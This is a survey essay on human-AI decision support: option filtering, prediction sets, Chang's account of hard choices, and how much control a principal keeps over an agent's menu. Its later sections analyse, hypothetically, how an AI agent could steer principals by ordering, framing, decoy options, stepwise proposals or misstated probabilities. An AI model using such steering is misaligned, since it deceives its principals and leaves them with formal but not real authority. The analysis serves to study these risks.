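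Milani Fard and Pineau used a web navigation game in which players had ten attempts to reach Wikipedia pages containing a target word. When a player clicked on a word, the game ran a search and jumped at random to one of the top eight results. The researchers modeled the game by sorting the pages into 20 topics and recording 200,000 moves. Some players had no help. For others, the game highlighted the words that a non-deterministic policy permitted with a tolerance of 0.1. The table gives the average number of pages each group found and a p-value for the difference.

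| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with hints | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

The study began with seven words but collected enough data for only four. The hints produced a significant gain for three of them, though the result for "military" was barely significant. There was no significant gain for "animal", where the computer did much worse than people and could add little useful guidance. Players could also click on words that weren't highlighted, so the hints were only recommendations. No group saw hints based only on the single best action, so the gain may have come from good advice rather than from having several options.

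In the wildfire game, by contrast, players could not choose an option outside the set. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. Each turn, the player put out one burning tile, while the others could spread the fire to their neighbors. The final score was the number of healthy tiles left. Each of the 1,600 participants played ten games.

Straitouri and colleagues trained a neural network on 150,000 simulated games to score the possible moves. At each turn, the system rescaled the scores from 0 for the worst move to 1 for the best, and allowed every move scoring within ε of the best. The player can do little except follow the AI when ε is 0, and gets effectively no help from it when ε is 1, because every move is allowed. The system also gave all moves except the best a small random boost, so that average results would change smoothly with ε. This let the researchers search efficiently for the best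 ε by testing the midpoints of intervals, dropping the intervals with poor results and halving the rest.

The study tested values of ε in steps of 0.01 up to 0.3 and in steps of 0.05 above that, up to 1. Players did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12, where they beat people playing alone by about 30% and the AI by just over 2%. Their scores also dominated those of both, so the improvement was not confined to the average.

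Since the two ends of the range correspond to the AI alone and the player alone, the best value of ε could not do worse on average than either. The experiment added evidence that a value in between does better than both. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that empirical studies typically fail to find people and AI doing better together than either does separately. But the game is simple, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to real decisions.

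Their ε is similar to Milani Fard and Pineau's but guarantees less. It limits how far each move can fall below the best one, on a scale that the system resets every turn, but it sets no minimum for the final score. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore allows a very small loss on a turn when all the moves are nearly equal, and a much larger one when they are far apart.

### Choosing from prediction sets

Most recent experiments ask people to classify things, such as the object in a photograph. A program scores the possible labels and shows the person a prediction set, which contains the most likely ones. Conformal prediction uses past examples to choose the cutoff score so that the set contains the right answer with a stated probability, such as 95%. Researchers call this coverage too, but it concerns one correct answer rather than a principal's preferences.

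*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with three tasks. People named objects in photographs that appeared for about a fifth of a second, identified emotions in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a program's top three labels, and 50 saw conformal sets, which were smaller when the program was more confident. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right answer about equally often. On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people in either of the other groups.

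However, the program alone was more accurate than the people it was helping on two of the three tasks. It identified 67.2% of the emotions correctly, compared with 59.1% for people with conformal sets. If accuracy were all that mattered, it would make sense to remove the human from those two tasks. Since people often don't score higher than the program, the case for reserving a choice for them cannot rest on accuracy.

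A larger study, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), found less benefit from the sets. Its 600 participants labeled photographs by choosing from 1,000 labels. Conformal sets helped most with hard images that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost. But on easy images with the same kinds of damage, people who saw a conformal set were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for those who saw only the program's best guess.

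When participants with conformal sets mislabeled an undamaged image, the set contained the correct label 60% of the time. On hard undamaged images, accuracy was 74.2% with smaller sets and 52.8% with larger ones. Some of that drop is probably due to the images, because the program produces large sets when an image is difficult. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use such a set is not well defined. The set comes with a probability that it contains the answer, but that probability does not tell a person how to choose among the options.

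### When the set leaves out the right answer

In both of those studies, people could choose a label outside the set, which a principal under the reserving design cannot do. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested what difference this makes. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people on 1,200 noisy images, each belonging to one of 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose from the set, while in the lenient version they could select "Other" and then pick any category.

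The strict version produced more correct answers than the lenient one at every competitive setting. On their own, people were right 76% of the time and the program 84.8%. With the lenient version, people sometimes found the right answer outside a set that lacked it. More often, they answered wrongly when the right answer was in the set. Requiring people to choose from the set prevented some of those mistakes, which gained more correct answers than it lost.

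The study also gives better evidence about the effect of set size than Zhang and colleagues' comparison, because the researchers showed people every set the program could produce for each image. Among images of similar difficulty, people were more accurate with smaller sets if the sets contained the right answer and the images were not too easy.

A system that improves accuracy on average can make particular people do worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harm when someone would have answered correctly alone but answers wrongly with the system. They assume that shrinking the set of options never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one as long as the right answer stays in the set. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the person would have been right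 alone and the set excludes the right answer. No experiment can confirm the assumption, because nobody can observe the same person answering the same question with and without the system.

Under this assumption, every setting that removed any labels caused some harm. The most accurate settings caused more harm than some users would accept, and the most accurate one exceeded a limit of 1% of cases. The method lets a user set such a limit in advance and uses records of people's unaided answers to find the settings that stay within it.

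The same thing can happen to an investor. Suppose the principal needs 10 to repay a loan and would have chosen A without any help. An agent with a 10% tolerance on expected return removes A and offers B and C. Both are good enough by the agent's score, but either one leaves the principal with an even chance of missing the payment. The agent's records would show no failure, because its score didn't take the loan into account.

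One way to reduce this kind of harm is to let people propose options before the machine filters them. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a system that starts with a person's own set of possible answers and combines it with the AI's predictions. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) states that the AI in such a system should, with high probability, keep the right answer if the person's set contains it and add it if not.

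For the investment agent, a similar rule would let the principal put A on the menu and stop the agent from removing it. The agent could not check the rule in the same way, because there is no right answer to compare the menu with. Even when there is a right answer, designers cannot rely on settings they calibrated beforehand if the process is repeated, because the AI's sets influence what people propose in the next round.

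## Why a person should settle what the rule leaves open

Once an agent has filtered its options, it could take any that remain. Projects A and B are both permissible, so investing in either would break no rule. If the agent chooses between them, what the principal loses depends on why both remain. The agent may not know what the principal prefers, it may lack facts that the principal has, or it may know everything relevant and still be unable to rank the projects because the values at stake do not determine a ranking.

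### What the principal's choice adds

Suppose the principal dislikes risk and would take A's certain 10 over B's gamble without hesitation. B stays in the set only because the dominance filter ignores attitudes to risk. When this principal picks A, the agent learns a preference the principal already had. The agent might also have learned it from a questionnaire or a record of past investments, and once it knows the preference, it can make the next such choice correctly without asking.

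Another principal must make a loan payment of 10 and has not told the agent. If the principal picks A, that choice takes the loan into account even if the principal never mentions it. Telling the agent about the loan would work equally well, but someone would first have to realize that the loan matters. Letting the principal choose means nobody has to list in advance every fact that might affect the decision.

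Suppose a principal has no debts, has told the agent everything, and still finds neither project better after long thought. Raising A from 10 to 10.5 doesn't make it the better project. There is no hidden preference or fact for the choice to reveal, so if the choice contributes anything, it must be something new.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests separating these cases by asking whether the choice would still be difficult for someone who knew all the facts and everything about what matters. It would not be difficult for an agent that knew about the dislike of risk or the loan. There is less reason to ask those two principals as agents get better at learning, and an agent that predicted their choices perfectly would serve them just as well as one that asked. Ruth Chang argues that predicting a choice cannot do what making it does. If she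 is right, prediction is not a substitute for asking the principal who is torn.

### Chang's argument

Chang's argument starts from the premise that some options are on a par. In *Hard Choices* (2017), a diner tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but the diner still doesn't find the pie tastier than the sorbet. By the small improvement test, the sorbet and the plain pie were therefore not equally tasty. Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people do judge this way.

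This rules out better, worse and equal, but the desserts might simply be impossible to compare. Chang denies this too. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, retell her argument about whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer, so it must be possible to compare a sculptor with a composer. She then describes how two options can differ in value:

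| Relation | Does the difference favor one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

In her view, options are on a par if they are very different in kind but similar in overall value. For example, an original but poorly developed essay and a well-written one that only repeats what the class covered may both deserve a B. She concedes that these conditions are not precise.

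Chang's next premise is that a coin toss is not an appropriate way to settle such a choice. She limits this to reasons that come from how the options compare, so a person in a hurry may still have a reason to toss a coin. Nothing in the comparison counts against tossing a coin between options that are equally good or incomparable, but she holds that the comparison never permits it when the options are on a par.

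The third premise is that a person can give an option value by committing to it. Facts about the options provide what Chang calls given reasons. When these are on a par, people can create a further, will-based reason by committing to some feature of an option. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and thereby have most reason to become a philosopher. Another person facing the same choice can commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer. Unlike a promise, a commitment does not need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it at any time.

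Finally, Chang claims that predicting a commitment does not create this value. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports her example of a person choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry as partners. Committing to Harry makes him the best person to spend a life with. A machine might correctly predict this commitment, but Harry remains on a par with the others unless the person makes it. If the machine treats him as the best without that commitment, its values no longer match the person's, so it has to stop and ask when options are on a par.

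However, Chang does not require people to commit when the machine asks. They can also drift, which means choosing an option intentionally, for reasons in its favor, without standing behind it. Cherwell reports that Chang thinks drifting would be a shame, but she counts it as rational. This weakens her case for asking, because people may often pass up the opportunity to commit, and software could also select an option and list the reasons in its favor.

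### Hiring Arun or Bing

*Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025), a workshop draft, applies the argument to a factory that uses software to find the best person for a job. Arun is highly productive but poor at solving problems and not much of a team player. Bing is less productive but creative and excellent in a team. The software ranks the two above all other applicants, labels the choice between them as hard, and refers it to the hiring committee.

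After a debate, the committee might commit the firm to productivity over creativity. It reports this to the software, which weights productivity just heavily enough to put Arun ahead, without changing any ranking it has already delivered. The software then applies the new weighting to later applicants.

The committee might instead drift toward Arun. The software then continues to treat the pair as a hard case, records that the committee chose Arun, and leaves the weights unchanged. Arun gets the job either way, so the hire doesn't show which of the two happened, and the committee has to tell the software.

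Chang describes two kinds of error that follow if the committee reports a commitment it never made. She gives no numbers, but a simple model shows how both arise. Suppose each candidate has scores out of 10 for productivity and creativity, and the committee's values allow any weight on productivity from 40% to 60%, with the rest on creativity. The software ranks one candidate above another only if that candidate's total is higher at every weight in the range. Otherwise, it labels the choice as hard. Bing leads Arun by 7.4 to 6.6 when the weight on productivity is 40% and trails by the same margin when it is 60%. To put Arun ahead at every weight, the software shifts the range to 51% to 71%.

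| Candidates | Productivity | Creativity | Result at 40–60% | Result at 51–71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun and Bing | 9 and 5 | 5 and 9 | Hard | Arun |
| Charlie and Delicia | 8 and 7 | 6 and 7 | Hard | Charlie |
| Ebo and Frances | 6 and 7 | 8 and 6 | Ebo | Hard |

If the committee lied, its real values are still those of the 40–60% range. It would find the choice between Charlie and Delicia hard, but the software ranks Charlie first and never refers the case. The software does refer the choice between Ebo and Frances, which the committee finds easy. The error over Charlie is more serious because nobody has reason to notice it. The error over Ebo also depends on how the software changes the range. If it dropped the weights below 51% but kept the upper limit of 60%, Ebo would still win at every weight, while Charlie would wrongly win under either method.

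Chang's claim is easy to defend in the case of a lie, but she also applies it to software that correctly predicts what the committee would commit to and adjusts the weights without asking. The committee would have adopted those weights after its debate, so someone could reply that it would have wanted Charlie ranked first. That ranking is an error only if the committee's values don't change until it actually commits. The ban on acting from predictions therefore depends on the premise that commitment creates value.

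Chang's proposal also carries answers forward to later choices, whereas the reserving design treats every answer as her software treats drifting and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. An agent could combine the two by changing its weights only when the principal explicitly reports a commitment.

### The Parity Model project

Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead a project to build software of this kind. Oxford's Faculty of Law, in *The Parity Model*, describes it as a one-year initiative with simplified "toy" models, and the UK's AI Security Institute lists it among its grants. The recruitment part of the project uses rule-based software, which lets people write in the criteria directly and refers hard choices to a hiring committee. The team is also prototyping an app for personal decisions, based on large language models. The user describes a choice, and the app assesses whether it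 is hard, goes through the values at stake, and asks what the user might commit to.

The logician Kit Fine is working on the mathematics. Chang says Fine's basic idea is to represent the approximate differences in value between options instead of giving each option its own value. The Faculty presents the work as a way to prompt further research and reports no tests of the prototypes. In February 2026, Chang told Cherwell that AI models still needed a fundamental rewiring.

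Laitinen and Sahlgren expect parity to be hard for machines to learn because it is not transitive. A slightly improved Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart, and Mozart is on a par with the original Michelangelo, but the improved version is better than the original. They conclude that training data would have to record parity as a feature of pairs, which would make the datasets hugely complex. For example, a hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs.

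The weights in the hiring example suggest this is too pessimistic. If Arun's productivity rises to 9.5, he is a better candidate than before, but both versions of him are unranked against Bing. The software gets this pattern from each candidate's scores and one range of weights, without data comparing pairs of candidates. It would still need a reliable way to find the range.

### Ignorance and vagueness

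Some philosophers think that in every hard choice, either one option is better or the two are equal, and people just don't know which. Rational choice theory encourages this view. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that under this theory no choice is difficult in principle, because a person who is maximizing something can at most find the calculation difficult.

The small improvement test alone does not refute this, because a diner who is very unsure how tart compares with sweet will still be unsure after the whipped cream is added. Chang therefore relies on cases where she thinks people have authority over the answer. Diners decide what tastes better to them, and patients decide whether severe pain for a week would hurt more than a moderate headache for a year. If the cream was too slight an improvement to notice, the cook can add a second dollop and some cinnamon. Where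 people lack this authority, she argues that they need only be certain enough to act, as they can be when they remember turning off the kitchen lights. They can be that certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equal.

The examples make it plausible that some choices are hard for reasons other than ignorance. They are less convincing about hiring, where the committee can't see how either candidate would turn out and has no special authority over who would do the job best. If the difficulty is ignorance, a person's choice contributes only information or judgment, and an agent that knew more than the committee would have a good claim to decide.

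Another explanation is that the difficulty comes from vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe the philosopher John Broome's comparison of Stonehenge with a series of churches, ranging from very impressive to not impressive at all. Some churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and some are less, and for those in between it is indeterminate which is more impressive. Chang replies that people can settle vague cases by stipulation. If it is unclear whether a picture shows a bus, someone can sharpen the definition of "bus". But no one should decide whether a child goes into foster care by tossing a coin between two definitions of the child's best interests.

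Those who side with Broome can deny that vagueness always permits an arbitrary decision. When a child's future depends on how someone makes a vague concept precise, it may matter a great deal who does it and how carefully. That would be a reason to give the decision to a responsible person, even without a fourth value relation. Chang thinks the mathematics of her model could be useful even if she is wrong about parity. The filtering and the menu would work the same way, but she would lose her reason for insisting on an actual choice.

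### Picking instead of choosing

Another objection is that an agent can take any permissible option, because none of them is a mistake. In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent and have no reason to favor either option. A shopper who takes one of several identical cans of soup is picking. *The Concept of Picking* argues that picking is as desirable as choosing in the right circumstances, since reasons sometimes fail to single out one option.

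Chang accepts picking when options are equally good, like the cans of soup. She calls an arbitrary selection between incomparable options "plumping" and doesn't consider it rational choice. She thinks neither picking nor plumping fits decisions about careers or marriage, which people treat as exercises of reason.

Wang disagrees about smaller decisions. In one example, a traveler is torn between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. A slight drop in price would not settle the choice, but Wang considers a coin toss entirely appropriate. Chang would still see something wrong with it. Wang's view seems more natural. It suggests that a coin toss is objectionable in a foster care case because so much is at stake, and not just because the options are on a par.

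Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, argues that what people should delegate cannot depend on the stakes, since they already let AI trade stocks and drive cars. It cannot depend on whether the decision is personal either, because it would be absurd for someone to ignore a correct answer about their ideal job just because the job is theirs. For Kozlovski, it depends on whether a right answer exists. This view is still compatible with Wang's example. An agent can reasonably make a high-stakes decision if it is good at finding the right answer, and a coin toss can settle a choice of holiday that has no right answer. The case for asking a person is strongest when the stakes are high and no answer is best.

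### Can a commitment create value?

The premise that people can give an option value by committing to it is the most controversial part of Chang's argument. If commitments could always create reasons, people could give themselves reasons to do terrible things. Chang avoids this by allowing commitments to create reasons only when the given reasons are on a par. She compares committing with stipulating what a word means, since both presuppose that the act can succeed. She also argues that if all reasons came from outside, people could only discover and obey them, and would not be free in any sense worth having.

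People can withdraw a commitment at any moment, so it is unclear how much committing to an option adds to wanting it. Joseph Raz, whom Chang discusses, thinks wanting is enough. He argues that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to take it, even though the want played no part in the comparison. Chang objects that this counts the want twice if it was relevant from the beginning, and changes the question if it was not. Her objection has less force against the reserving design, in which the agent deliberately leaves the principal's wants out of the comparison and the principal brings them in afterward. However, if an agent could predict what the principal would want, it could act on that prediction, so Raz's view does not show that the principal must actually choose.

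Goodman cites psychological evidence that people often form preferences while they are choosing. If so, there may be no preference for an agent to predict until it asks, whether or not commitments create value. The same research found that people give systematically different answers when asked to choose between things than when asked to price them, so the answer an agent gets depends partly on how it asks.

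Letting people choose also lets them shape who they become, which is a reason that does not depend on creating value. Chang asked her interviewer at Cherwell to imagine parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. The choices need not be bad, and the child can rationally go along with them if the options are on a par, but a child who always does so becomes the person the parents wanted. Kozlovski similarly compares people who face a hard choice to authors, because they are deciding what kind of person to be rather than looking for a correct answer.

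The value of shaping one's own life is a strong reason for a person to settle a choice about a career or a marriage. It is weaker for a company deciding between two investments, because a company has much less of a self to shape. It also applies poorly when someone decides for another person. Chang argues that when judges differ over a sentence, some of the variation reflects hard cases with several legitimate answers, not error. But a defendant who gets the longer sentence because of a judge's commitment may see little advantage over a coin toss. The judge may have a legal right to decide, but the value of shaping one's own life does not explain that right.

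### Goodman's stronger conclusion

Chang wants machines to recognize hard choices and refer them to people. Goodman accepts her account of parity and draws the stronger conclusion that AI cannot and should not resolve such choices.

Goodman argues that machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no objective function can represent options that are on a par. Goodman also denies that a machine could learn a person's missing ranking by observation, since part of what people value depends on reasons that they create themselves and that their behavior does not reveal.

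Goodman's main example is fairness in a hiring algorithm, for which researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions. Some require men and women to have the same chance of a positive result, while others require treating men and women with similar characteristics similarly. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three natural conditions generally conflict, even in approximate form: scores should be equally well calibrated for each group, good candidates should get the same average score in each group, and so should poor candidates. Goodman infers that some definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. Drifting into a definition without committing to it is dangerous here, and Goodman cites Hannah Arendt's criticism of those who went along with the Nazis without conviction.

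Designers must give something up because the definitions conflict, but this does not mean the definitions are on a par. One may be clearly better for a particular use. For example, if employers interview everyone the algorithm recommends, overlooking good candidates may matter much more than recommending poor ones. The argument about objective functions also applies only to systems that use a single number. A dominance filter does not use one, so it can leave A and B unranked.

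The word "cannot" also needs qualifying because, as Kozlovski points out, it would be easy to write an algorithm that tells people what to do in a hard choice. The algorithm could not commit to the answer on their behalf, but that matters only if something depends on the commitment. Goodman's example does show that some hard choices arise before an agent has any options to filter. Someone has to decide what counts as fair, or which attitudes to risk the filter should respect, and the principal who later sees the options may have had no part in that decision.

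In practice Goodman has moved closer to Chang's approach. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, Goodman leads an early-stage project with senior American and British officers on algorithms that recognize hard choices and help commanders navigate them.

### Recognizing a hard choice

An agent can refer hard choices to people only if it can recognize them. Wang argues that current agents cannot, because their designers built them to optimize, and calls this the Identification Problem. An agent that adds up weighted objectives either scores one option higher or scores the options equally, so no choice appears hard to it. Pareto optimization has the opposite problem, because it leaves too many pairs of options unranked.

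Wang illustrates this with a shopper who can have 3 apples and 4 oranges, or 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither bundle has more of both fruits, so Pareto optimization keeps both. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between them, another may find them incommensurable (Wang's term for unranked), and a third may strongly prefer one. The method gives the same result for all three, and no later step in standard systems recovers the difference. Wang's most extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where the method keeps both options if the objectives are lives and cake.

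Measuring an agent's indecision does not help either. A system that gives each option a probability of 50% may be uncertain, or the options may be equal. Large language models can generate explanations of why a decision is hard, but Wang regards this as role-play because the model is not weighing objectives of its own. In principle, a model could learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but few people know the concept, and their past choices rarely show whether they had a preference, picked arbitrarily or made up their minds by deliberating. Records of those choices can therefore mislead an agent.

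Wang does not think machines must find choices hard just because people do. People have long relied on ordinary computer programs that never find choices hard, and Wang criticizes Chang for not explaining why AI should be different. If designers give an agent several human values to follow, and no exact trade-off between them is correct, any single set of weights misrepresents those values. This problem becomes more serious as agents take on more general work with less supervision.

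An agent that reserves choices could avoid the Identification Problem by referring every unranked pair to its principal. But it would then waste the principal's time on choices like the one about the cake. It also wouldn't know whether an answer reveals a standing preference it can reuse.

Wang's remedy is an ensemble of scoring functions, or reward models. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members each have a definite ranking. Each reward model in the ensemble corresponds to a juror and has its own exact weights. The agent prefers an option if every model scores it highest, is indifferent if every model scores the options equally, and treats the choice as hard if the models disagree.

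The hiring example needs only two jurors, one who gives productivity 40% of the weight and one who gives it 60%. Both favor Ebo over Frances but disagree about Arun and Bing. They still disagree if Arun's productivity rises to 9.5, but both rank him above Bing if his creativity rises from 5 to 7.

A designer who thought one weighting was correct, but did not know which, could build the same ensemble. Engineers already use ranges of weights this way in robust optimization. Wang says the difference is that the ensemble rests on the assumption that no single weighting is correct, even for someone with complete knowledge. But the designer makes that assumption, and the jurors' scores cannot confirm it. If every juror put enough weight on human lives, the ensemble would spare the principal the question about cake. But the principal could not tell from the ensemble whether a disagreement over Arun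 and Bing came from the values at stake or from the designer's ignorance.

Even a perfect ensemble would leave what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Unlike people, agents cannot form new preferences by deliberating. Some self-modifying systems change their own reward models to a limited extent, but only under higher-level rules that humans wrote for human purposes. An agent with more freedom might be easier to hold accountable for its choices, but its objectives would be harder to track. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build such an agent, since people may want to keep some trade-offs for themselves even if a machine could make them. Wang also notes that asking a person is not always practical when decisions come fast.

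## How much control the final choice gives

When an agent recognizes a hard choice and refers it to its principal, the principal makes the final decision, but only among the options the agent selected.

A simple way to divide control between the agent and the principal is to count yes-or-no decisions. Picking one of 1,024 options takes ten, because each decision can halve the number of options that remain. An agent that cuts 1,024 options to 4 makes eight of these decisions and leaves two to the principal. In general, if the agent cuts n options to m, the principal's share is log m / log n, which here is 20%.

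### What the count misses

Suppose 1,024 apartments cover every combination of ten yes-or-no features. The agent offers four in the same building that differ only in the color of the front door and the pattern of the bathroom tiles. The principal still decides two of the ten features, but doesn't care about either.

Another principal cares only about having a garden and living near work. If the four apartments cover the four combinations of these features, this principal also makes two of the ten decisions, and those two settle everything the principal cares about. The agent's eight decisions were about details such as doors and tiles.

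A principal who cares about all ten features has much less control, even if the four apartments differ in all of them. For example, if the only apartments on the menu with gardens are far from work, the principal can't choose one that has a garden and is near work.

The count also doesn't reflect how good the discarded options were. The principal lost nothing from the agent's eight decisions if the 1,020 discarded apartments were all dominated. But if the agent discarded 1,020 at random, the principal's favorite had only a 1 in 256 chance of being on the menu.

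Two other quantities are more informative. The loss from the menu is how much better the principal's favorite among all the options is than their favorite on the menu. The coverage guarantee makes this loss zero for every principal in the class. The stake in the choice is how much worse off the principal would be, on average, if someone picked from the menu at random. This stake is zero for the near-identical apartments, but large for a menu of projects A and B if any return below 8 would bankrupt the principal.

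Both quantities assume that the principal ranks the options. A principal who is truly torn between A and B may be no worse off with one than with the other, so the stake cannot measure what they gain by choosing.

### A voter who can only accept or reject

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a similar division of control in votes on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent, whom they call the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If voters reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

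Suppose a single voter wants a budget of 50 and likes a budget less the further it is from 50 in either direction. The fallback is 20, which is 30 too low, so the voter will accept any proposal up to 80, which is 30 too high. (This assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that a voter who is indifferent votes yes.) A setter who wants to spend as much as possible proposes 80, and the voter accepts. The voter was free to refuse, but is no better off than with the fallback.

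For any fallback q below 50, the setter can get 100 − q, which is 100 if the fallback is 0 but only 60 if it is 40. At a fallback of 50 or more, the setter can't gain anything by making a proposal. A worse fallback therefore gives the setter more power. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some taxes without asking them, because this improves the fallback.

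They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where the fallback for each school district depended on its tax base in 1916. Their model predicts that, among otherwise similar districts, those with a low 1916 base now spend more, because their voters face a worse fallback. If proposals had to compete, the fallback should make no difference.

The setter need not be selfish. Romer and Rosenthal note that a superintendent may sincerely believe the community needs the spending, and an AI agent could produce the same result just because its scores overvalue something. The model assumes the setter knows exactly what voters want. A setter who was unsure would have to leave a margin for error, so an agent that learns more about its principal gains more power over the outcome.

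A longer menu doesn't help the voter if the setter decides what goes on it. The setter can offer 80, 85 and 90, and the voter will take 80. But if the menu must include every permissible option, and the decision rule permits every budget from 20 to 100, the voter takes 50. The setter then has no power, though whoever writes the rule may still have some. For example, if the rule permits nothing below 65 and the fallback is still 20, the voter takes 65.

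The voter can also get 50 by adding it to the menu, but this works less well when adding an option takes effort. If the effort is as bad for the voter as a budget x away from the ideal, the setter gets 50 + x, up to the limit of 80. For example, if x is 10, the setter can offer 60, and the voter has no reason to add anything.

Groups are easier to steer if the setter can keep making proposals. Suppose three department heads split a budget of 99 equally, and the agent wants to move the money into a central fund. It needs two votes each time:

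| Proposal | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Central fund | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | |
| First | 34 | 34 | 0 | 31 | 1 and 2 |
| Second | 35 | 0 | 1 | 63 | 1 and 3 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 | 2 and 3 |

A majority approves every step, yet all three heads lose almost everything. These voters look only one step ahead, but *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that foresight does not protect voters under a condition that holds in many settings, including problems of dividing money. The setter then gets her favorite outcome whatever the initial fallback. A single voter with a complete ranking is safer, because each accepted proposal must be at least as good for that voter as the one before.

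### Formal and real authority

The voter in the budget example at least knows what a budget of 80 means, whereas a principal may be unable to judge any of the options without help.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board of directors with formal authority over a project may approve it without examining it because the managers know much more about it, in which case the managers have real authority.

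In their model, several projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would choose blindly. The principal learns the payoffs with probability p and the agent learns them with probability q. An informed principal picks the best project, worth B. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent recommends, which is worth a fraction α of B on average. The principal can therefore expect

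pB + (1 − p)qαB,

minus the cost of investigating. If B is 100, p is 0.2, q is 0.9 and α is 0.5, the total is 20 + 36 = 56. The principal decides in 20% of cases and approves the agent's favorite in 72%. In the other 8%, neither of them knows enough to act. Approving without knowledge is sensible here, since a principal who refused to do it would give up 36 of the 56.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to the agent, including when the principal has too many decisions to make or too little time to make them. The principal could keep more authority by investigating more, but besides taking effort, this makes the agent search less, because the agent gains less from finding a good project if the principal is likely to overrule it. An AI agent that always searches equally hard would avoid this problem.

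The agent in this model also chooses which payoffs to report from those it has learned, much as an AI agent chooses what to put on a menu. A principal who can verify the chance that B returns less than 10 can use it to protect a loan payment the agent doesn't know about. But if the principal has to take the agent's word for that chance, the agent could misstate it to get B chosen.

### Order and description

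The order in which an agent lists the options can influence the choice, even if the menu is complete and truthful. If projects A and B are both acceptable, a principal who reads from the top and takes the first acceptable project will choose A over B if the agent lists A first.

Wording can have a large effect too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the people who read this description, 72% chose the certain program. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22% chose the certain program. The outcomes and probabilities were identical in both versions, so an auditor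 who checked only those would find no difference between the menus.

An agent can also steer the principal by including a bad option. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people choose an option more often when the menu also contains a slightly worse version of it. Later experiments found this effect mainly when numbers describe the options, as they would on an investment menu. Project C could be such a decoy because B dominates it and A does not, so a menu of A, B and C might push principals toward B. The dominance filter prevents this by removing C, but a 20% tolerance on average returns keeps C on the menu.

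### Software that only displays options

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI would be much safer if it displayed options and left people to act on them. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who doesn't like it can change the settings and get another. A tool and an agent both calculate which action scores highest, but the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, since it isn't trying to get the user to do anything.

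Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, the organization Karnofsky was criticizing, replied that this sounds simple only when described in English. Software can't check every possible action in a difficult planning problem because there are too many, so it must take shortcuts, which affect the plans it finds.

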